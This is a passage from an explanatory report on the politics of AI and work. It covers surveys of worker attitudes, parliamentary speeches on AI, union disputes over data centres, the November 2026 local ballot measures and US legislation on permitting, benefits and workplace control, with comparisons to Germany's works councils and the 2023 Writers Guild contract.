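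| Industry: redistribution | More support | More support | No clear link | No clear link |

Where the table shows a link, worried workers leaned left. Among intrinsic workers, a typical increase in concern about their industry was associated with 18% lower odds of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Worry was only weakly linked to support for redistribution. British workers of both types who expected AI to harm their industry were also more likely to think the economic and political system was rigged, but this distrust did not come with greater support for the populist right.

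The contrast with the robot studies has several possible explanations. Jacobs's category includes right-wing as well as populist parties, so it is broader than the radical right that Anelli and colleagues studied. AI also worries different people. About 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their jobs, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. In the UK, white-collar workers who thought this supported redistribution more than those who didn't, but there was no such difference among manual and service workers.

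The results give little support to the idea that losing meaning in their work drives workers to the populist right. When they felt threatened, workers who wanted more than pay from their jobs were no more drawn to those parties than workers who cared mainly about pay. The first group did become more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics if they expected it to harm jobs in their industry. But a general dislike of AI could explain both answers, and Jacobs accepts that similar wording in the questions may account for part of the link.

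### Expecting to lose a job and losing one

Workers who expect AI to take over their jobs may not be afraid of it. Among those who expected this, 54% of status-driven workers and 48% of the community type thought AI would have a positive effect on the number of jobs in their industry, compared with only 23% of transactional workers. Some may have expected to find better work, or looked forward to giving up the job they had. Jacobs also found that people who felt more threatened would accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave their jobs, though the survey cannot show whether feeling threatened was the reason.

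The answers about job threat come only from employed respondents and exclude the 1,128 who had no job, including any who had already lost their jobs to AI. The survey therefore measures what employed people expect, and cannot show how displaced workers or graduates who never found a first job would vote.

The robot studies come closer to real experience because the robots were already in use, but they too estimate who was affected. Their evidence of political behaviour is better. Frey and colleagues used official election results, and Anelli and colleagues used people's reports of how they had voted. Jacobs asked how people intended to vote, and they may change their minds or not vote at all. No study here tracks how people who lost work to AI actually voted.

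### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Voters can choose only among the policies that parties offer. Chueri and Törnberg examined those offers in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. They worked in three steps:

1. They searched the speeches for words about AI and automation in many languages, which gave 19,411 results.
2. A Google language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which of these speeches connected the technology with work. It selected 5,317.
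3. The model labelled each speech according to whether it treated AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and which policies it supported. A speech could receive more than one label.

The model's input did not include the speaker's party. In a sample of 538 speeches, its labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human reader's 98% of the time. Its policy labels were less accurate but still good.

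Only one speech in 285 dealt with AI and work. The share of speeches on the subject rose from about 0.2% in 2023 to nearly 0.6% in early 2026. In 2026, 1.7% of speeches mentioned AI at all.

Of the responses in these speeches, 55.2% were enablement and investment, which means helping businesses and public bodies adopt AI. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Chueri and Törnberg defined compensation broadly enough to include unemployment benefits, a basic income and shorter working hours.

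Parties disagreed most about whether AI was a danger to workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described it as a threat, and these parties mainly favoured regulation. Greens also tended to see a threat, but were evenly divided between regulation and investment. Social democrats described AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity, and favoured investment overall. Governing parties were somewhat more enthusiastic about adoption than opposition parties with similar politics.

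Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mainly saw AI as an opportunity and wanted to encourage its adoption. The radical right won votes from people exposed to robots, but in parliament it has mostly promoted AI. The study could have missed part of the radical right's response, because its search would not have found a speech that blamed immigrants for job losses and never mentioned technology.

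### What workers want and what parties offer

In survey research reviewed by Chueri and Törnberg, people have views on how quickly employers adopt technology as well as on what should happen to those who lose from it. Workers at risk of automation tend to support income protection, but not necessarily training and similar investment. In a 2017 Pew survey of American adults, cited by Frey and colleagues, 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper, and 85% favoured restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work.

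| Policy | Evidence of public support | Share of responses in parliaments | Parties most in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower adoption, limits and regulation | Majority support in the US in 2017 | 21.8% | Radical left, then greens |
| Training | Uncertain among workers at risk | 20.6% | Similar across party families |
| Income support | Common among workers at risk | 2.3% | Mainly the left |
| Investment and faster adoption | Some support | 55.2% | Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right |

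The table suggests that parties offer less income support and less restriction than many workers want. But the sources cover different people, countries and years, and Chueri and Törnberg warn that they cannot prove a gap between voters and parties. Pew also asked its questions before generative AI, and did not mention that limits might lead to higher prices or lost business.

The broad categories make parties' offers to workers look more generous than they were. The largest part of "regulation" concerned copyright, the media and creative industries. Only 27% concerned protecting jobs, and another 13% concerned platform work, human oversight and the use of algorithms to manage staff. Together these two groups make up about 9% of all responses. Less than half of "training" concerned retraining employees, and the rest concerned schools, research and AI specialists.

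These details bear on the expectation that governments will grant compensation before control. Retraining and income support together made up about 12% of responses, slightly more than the 9% for control over jobs and management. But the difference is small, the narrower categories are exploratory, and proposals made in speeches may not become law. For now, voters who want employers to adopt AI more slowly will hear that position mainly from the radical left, whose other policies may not appeal to them.

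## Alliances and divisions over AI and jobs in 2026

When politicians discuss AI and work in parliament, they mostly talk about adopting AI faster. Organised groups in the United States disagree much more. The most visible opposition has come from people who live near data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports that some unions have organised against AI in their own workplaces, but that the labour movement as a whole has not led a campaign against it.

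The table shows what the main groups could gain or lose from AI and data centre construction. The entries on gains and losses are partly judgements about each group's interests.

| Group | Could gain | Could lose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building-trades unions | Construction work, apprenticeships | That work, if projects stop | Defend data centres |
| Office workers' union (OPEIU) | Little from construction | Members' jobs | Its president wants unions to oppose data centres |
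| Teachers' union (AFT) | Training, influence over AI in schools | Some control over teaching | Works with AI companies, supports taxing them |
| People living near data centres | Tax revenue, some local jobs | Cheap power, water, land, quiet | Mostly vote for restrictions |
| AI companies and their investors | Faster expansion | Time and money, if towns refuse | Fund candidates, hire union builders |
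| Energy companies | Customers, quicker permits | Little | Supported the new permitting law |

Young people whom firms never hired are missing from the table because they usually have no union or other group to represent them.

### Why electricians and office workers disagree

Construction workers can earn high hourly pay but often have gaps between jobs, and most building work other than data centres has been shrinking. In June 2026, US spending on private non-residential construction excluding data centres was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. According to Mills Rodrigo, members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) in northern Virginia are working far longer hours because of data centre construction, and the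 local has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

Technology companies have given contracts to unionised builders and gained political support in return. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI. In April it announced a labour agreement covering a data-centre campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. Construction unions have also led the resistance to moratoriums on new data centres.

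Two union officials argued about data centres in newspapers. In August, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, wrote in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the *Guardian* in September. According to Mills Rodrigo's summary, Turner wanted unions to unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

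Both arguments have gaps. People streamed films and banked online long before the AI boom, so those services do not explain why companies need to build so much so quickly. Turner's plan might not protect many office jobs, because employers can use AI that runs on computers in another state or country. Blocking a few buildings would not make AI scarcer or more expensive, though blocking enough of them could.

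The American Federation of Teachers, by contrast, works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national moratorium on data centres, but said the union does not support one. Leaders of the wider labour movement have also been reluctant to side with opponents of data centres, because this would mean opposing some of their most powerful member unions.

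The weavers' history weakly suggests that workers who gain from a technology will split from those who lose. The dispute between electricians and office workers is stronger evidence for this, but it is still an imperfect test because the electricians gain from building data centres, not from using AI in their work. A split between senior programmers and the juniors whom firms no longer hire would be a better test.

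The electricians' position also complicates the expectation, drawn from the Swing riots, that unrest will be greater where other jobs are scarce. In 2026, a shortage of other building work gave construction unions more reason to defend data centres. Scarce work can so increase support for a technology that provides jobs, as well as opposition to one that takes them.

### The ballots of November 2026

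On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, many towns voted on whether to restrict data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counts nearly 40 measures in ten states. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development.

Other counts differ slightly. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in ten states, while *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives thirteen states. These differences don't affect the result. In Ohio, all ten cities and villages that voted on charter amendments to restrict large data centres passed them, several with more than 70% of the vote.

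The 77% figure does not measure national opinion. Citizens' campaigns started more than half of the measures, and people are most likely to organise a campaign where a project is already unpopular. However, national polling also shows opposition. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Someone can object to a nearby data centre and still use AI every day, so the poll is weaker evidence of opposition to AI itself.

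Several winning candidates also campaigned on the subject. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in building data centres. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged the sitting governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, after a 2025 campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue.

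The industry spent heavily on the other side. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, belongs to a network that spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona. The group's donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock, who writes as a critic of the industry, thinks it got little in return. But Ruddock accepts that one issue rarely decides a state or national race, and voters in November were also worried about the cost of living and the Trump administration's conduct.

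Unlike the weavers, these residents could put a question on the ballot themselves. They won binding local limits on a technology industry before Congress had created any new benefits for workers who lose jobs to AI. But they were not acting as displaced workers, and a town that can refuse planning permission has no similar power over how employers use AI.

### Bills, land, jobs and distrust

Electricity prices are the most common reason given in accounts of the vote. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he asked about their problems. Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026) also lists electricity bills first among residents' concerns, followed by water use and noise.

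Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports concern about land use, local control and the economic effects of AI, as well as energy bills. Mahoney connects the vote to an older campaign against pollution in Black neighbourhoods, especially around a Memphis site belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Campaigners there wanted a say in whether anyone could build such a site.

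Resentment of technology companies is harder to separate from worries about money. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a campaign group in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same officials close schools for lack of funds while "giving billions to data centers". Ruddock cites research projecting that the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. This is distrust of a bargain between companies and politicians more than of the technology.

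Fear of losing a job to AI appears least often. Betz's mention of economic effects could include it, but supporters of data centres also cite jobs as a reason to build them. These are reporters' and organisers' accounts, not an exit poll, so they can't show how many people voted for each reason, but they suggest that the ballots were mainly about the drawbacks of having a data centre nearby.

Voters' reasons affect what could satisfy them. A rule that makes companies pay for their own electricity could reassure someone worried about bills, but it would not reassure a clerk who expects AI to take over office work.

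### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress passed such a rule within a month of the election, as part of a much larger law that also makes data centres easier to build. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. The jobs in its name are mainly in building power lines, pipelines, power stations and other infrastructure.

According to Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, and the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, a summary by one of its sponsors, the law:

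- limits the length and scope of environmental reviews;
- restricts lawsuits over permits;
- protects permits that the government has already issued;
- gives federal regulators more power to approve major power lines between states;
- requires data centres to pay the transmission costs they create.

Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue, down from five years.

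The charge on data centres is the part that responds most directly to voters' complaints. Edwards reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democratic sponsor, based on work by the consultancy Grid Strategies. Data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, which is $35 billion more than under the old rules. If the whole difference went to the roughly 130 million US households, each would save:

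$35 billion ÷ 10 years ÷ 130 million households ≈ $27 a year

Households would save less if businesses shared the reduction. The saving could also disappear if faster construction raised electricity prices. The Department of Energy found that data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, another Democratic sponsor, said the law would end "data center free-loading". Energy Secretary Chris Wright said developers would have to supply their own power and keep nearby electricity prices from rising, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Clean-energy companies supported the law because wind and solar farms often need long new power lines to reach their customers.

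Opponents thought Congress had given up too much in exchange. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry, with only token protection for electricity customers. The saving of $27 or less a year gives that criticism some support. The Sierra Club and other environmental groups objected to weaker reviews and shorter deadlines for lawsuits. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted against the bill, saying its changes to historic-preservation law would undermine the sovereignty of Native American tribes.

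AI Now also argues that the law overrides the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies. It is unclear how far this applies to November's ballot measures. The sponsor's summary describes new federal powers over power lines, not over where data centres are built, so many local bans may survive. But a town that has refused a data centre could now find it harder to stop a power line that serves one elsewhere.

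An unusual alliance of fossil-fuel and renewable-energy companies, large business groups and many unions supported the law, while most environmental groups opposed it. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, reports that the House approved it by 249 to 176. Most House Democrats voted against it, but 46 voted for it.

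Even some of the companies that would pay had accepted the principle. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that Google and Microsoft supported an earlier proposal, the Ratepayer Protection Act. A large company can often afford such a charge if its competitors have to pay it too. Some masters had reasoned the same way about a legal minimum wage.

Like the campaign for a ten-hour day, this alliance brought together people with different motives. It is good evidence that a reform can pass when several groups each have their own stake in it. But most of the workers in the alliance expected to gain from construction. Office workers who might lose their jobs had no alliance as strong.

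### Benefits, training and a tax on AI companies

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or support the industry, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers the main proposals related to work. It lists layoff reporting separately because information neither compensates workers nor gives them control.

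| Proposal | Main sponsors | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Senator Ron Wyden (Democrat) | Compensation | Introduced in October 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Senator Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Mainly compensation | Introduced in September 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) | Information | Introduced in November 2025 |
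| California workplace AI bills | State legislators, with union support | Control | Unions were seeking the governor's signature in September 2026 |
| PRO Act | Congressional Democrats | Control, through bargaining | Passed the House in 2020 and 2021, but not the Senate |
| Data-centre moratorium | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Control | Introduced in 2026 |

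Wyden's bill would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Tying benefits to the unemployment rate saves money when jobs are plentiful, but it could leave out the people AI has affected most so far. If the unemployment rate rose by five percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the workforce, the national rate would rise by only half a point (0.1 × 5), which might not trigger the extra benefits.

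Even if it did, graduates looking for a first job would rarely qualify. A trigger based only on unemployment would also exclude people who had work but were badly paid, as Canning's test for helping weavers did in 1827.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill is broader. It would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Supporters describe a tax on large technology companies that would pay for training, apprenticeships, help for people starting businesses, and better unemployment benefits. Some also welcome provisions to give workers a voice in how the economy adapts, so the bill goes beyond compensation.

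The Act's supporters form a wide alliance. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, includes endorsements from the presidents of the AFT and the Teamsters, a local of the food workers' union, the civil-rights leader Al Sharpton, and the governor of the Gila River Indian Community. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, also supports the Act, though he does not speak for the companies that would pay the tax. Because Kelly's office collected these statements, we cannot use them to judge how strong the opposition is.

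The endorsements show that unions can agree on compensation even when they disagree about data centres. The AFT helps AI companies train teachers and also wants those companies to pay for workers' losses. Unions can support a tax on AI profits without taking a position on whether to slow the technology down.

One part of Kelly's plan, a large expansion of national service jobs, could soon help people who have been shut out of work. The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, says it could give entry-level workers paid experience that AI has made harder to get. The expansion is still only a proposal, but if Congress passed it quickly, that would count against the expectation that reforms mostly reach later workers.

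### Counting layoffs

The Hawley–Warner bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has proposed a much broader AI law that also addresses the subject. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* shows that the bill defines "AI-Related Job Effects" and the employers and employees it covers.

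Regular layoff reports would be better than the reasons companies now choose to announce, but employers would still decide whether to blame AI. A useful law would also need to require hiring figures, since layoff reports don't count people firms never hired.

These bills resemble Maxwell's 1835 fallback proposal to publish weaving prices. They have attracted members of both parties for a similar reason: politicians can agree to collect information before they agree on a remedy. This fits the expectation that governments will hold inquiries before they impose controls.

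### Control over employers and data centres

California's unions have asked more directly for control over AI at work. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. In September 2026 unions were urging him to sign new workplace protections, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026). These protections had not become law, so they cannot yet count as a success for the unions.

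The weavers' record suggests that workers whose claims fail will seek more political power. California's unions count somewhat against this, because they returned to the same governor with similar requests. But they already had votes, money and allies in the legislature, so they had less reason than the weavers to think the political system had to change before they could win.

National union groups want more power as well as particular protections. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. The paper argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need unions to win protection, and it recommends the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. An earlier paper in the same series dealt with unemployment insurance, so these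 groups are asking for both compensation and control.

The PRO Act would make it easier to form a union. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract, either could ask for mediation, and an arbitration panel could then set the terms. This arbitration would be far more useful to workers than the kind offered by the Arbitration Act of 1800, because they would already have a union.

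Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to halt new AI data centres until Congress regulates AI. Their bill would then require new data centres not to raise people's utility bills or harm the environment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to advance while Republicans controlled both houses. Democrats won the midterms, but many disagree about data centres, construction unions oppose a halt, and the president could veto one.

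In December Congress therefore adopted a control measure that put a price on expansion without stopping it. The charge came before any of the benefits that Wyden and Kelly had proposed, contrary to the expectation that compensation comes before control. But that expectation concerned how employers use AI, and the charge governs only who pays for electricity.

### Limits won by bargaining

The Economic Policy Institute notes that some unions have already won limits on surveillance or protection against displacement through collective bargaining, without a new law. One of the best-known examples is the contract that the Writers Guild of America won from film and television studios in 2023 after a 148-day strike.

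The writers feared that a studio would generate a poor script with AI and then pay a writer less to fix it than to write an original script. Under the contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. A studio cannot make a writer use AI, and it must tell the writer if any material it provides was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

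These rules protect pay by defining what counts as a writer's work. Handloom weavers lacked that protection when masters lengthened the piece without raising the rate. The contract also covered the major studios together, which made it harder for one to undercut the rest. Manufacturers in Lancashire and Paisley had struggled with such undercutting when they tried to keep to voluntary prices.

The writers won a form of control without waiting for a new law or new benefits. Unlike displaced workers, however, they still had jobs, and studios needed their scripts. Actors, who had their own reasons to fear AI, joined them on strike in July. The result supports the expectation that workers need allies with a stake of their own. It would be hard to repeat in most offices, since few have a union.

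### Works councils in Germany

German employees have some control over workplace technology through their elected works councils. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, councils have also had the right to bring in an outside expert when they have to assess an AI system.

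This power has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts. The employer could not see how individuals used the program, so the court found that the council had no right to block it on monitoring grounds.

German law treats job losses differently from surveillance. When a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change, such as large-scale layoffs, it must negotiate with the works council over whether and how to proceed. The council generally cannot force an agreement on this, but it can usually obtain a binding "social plan" that reduces workers' financial losses, often through severance pay. German workers facing displacement therefore have a stronger right to compensation than to control over the decision, much as the weavers' history would suggest. Their power over monitoring,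 however, was already in place half a century before generative AI arrived.
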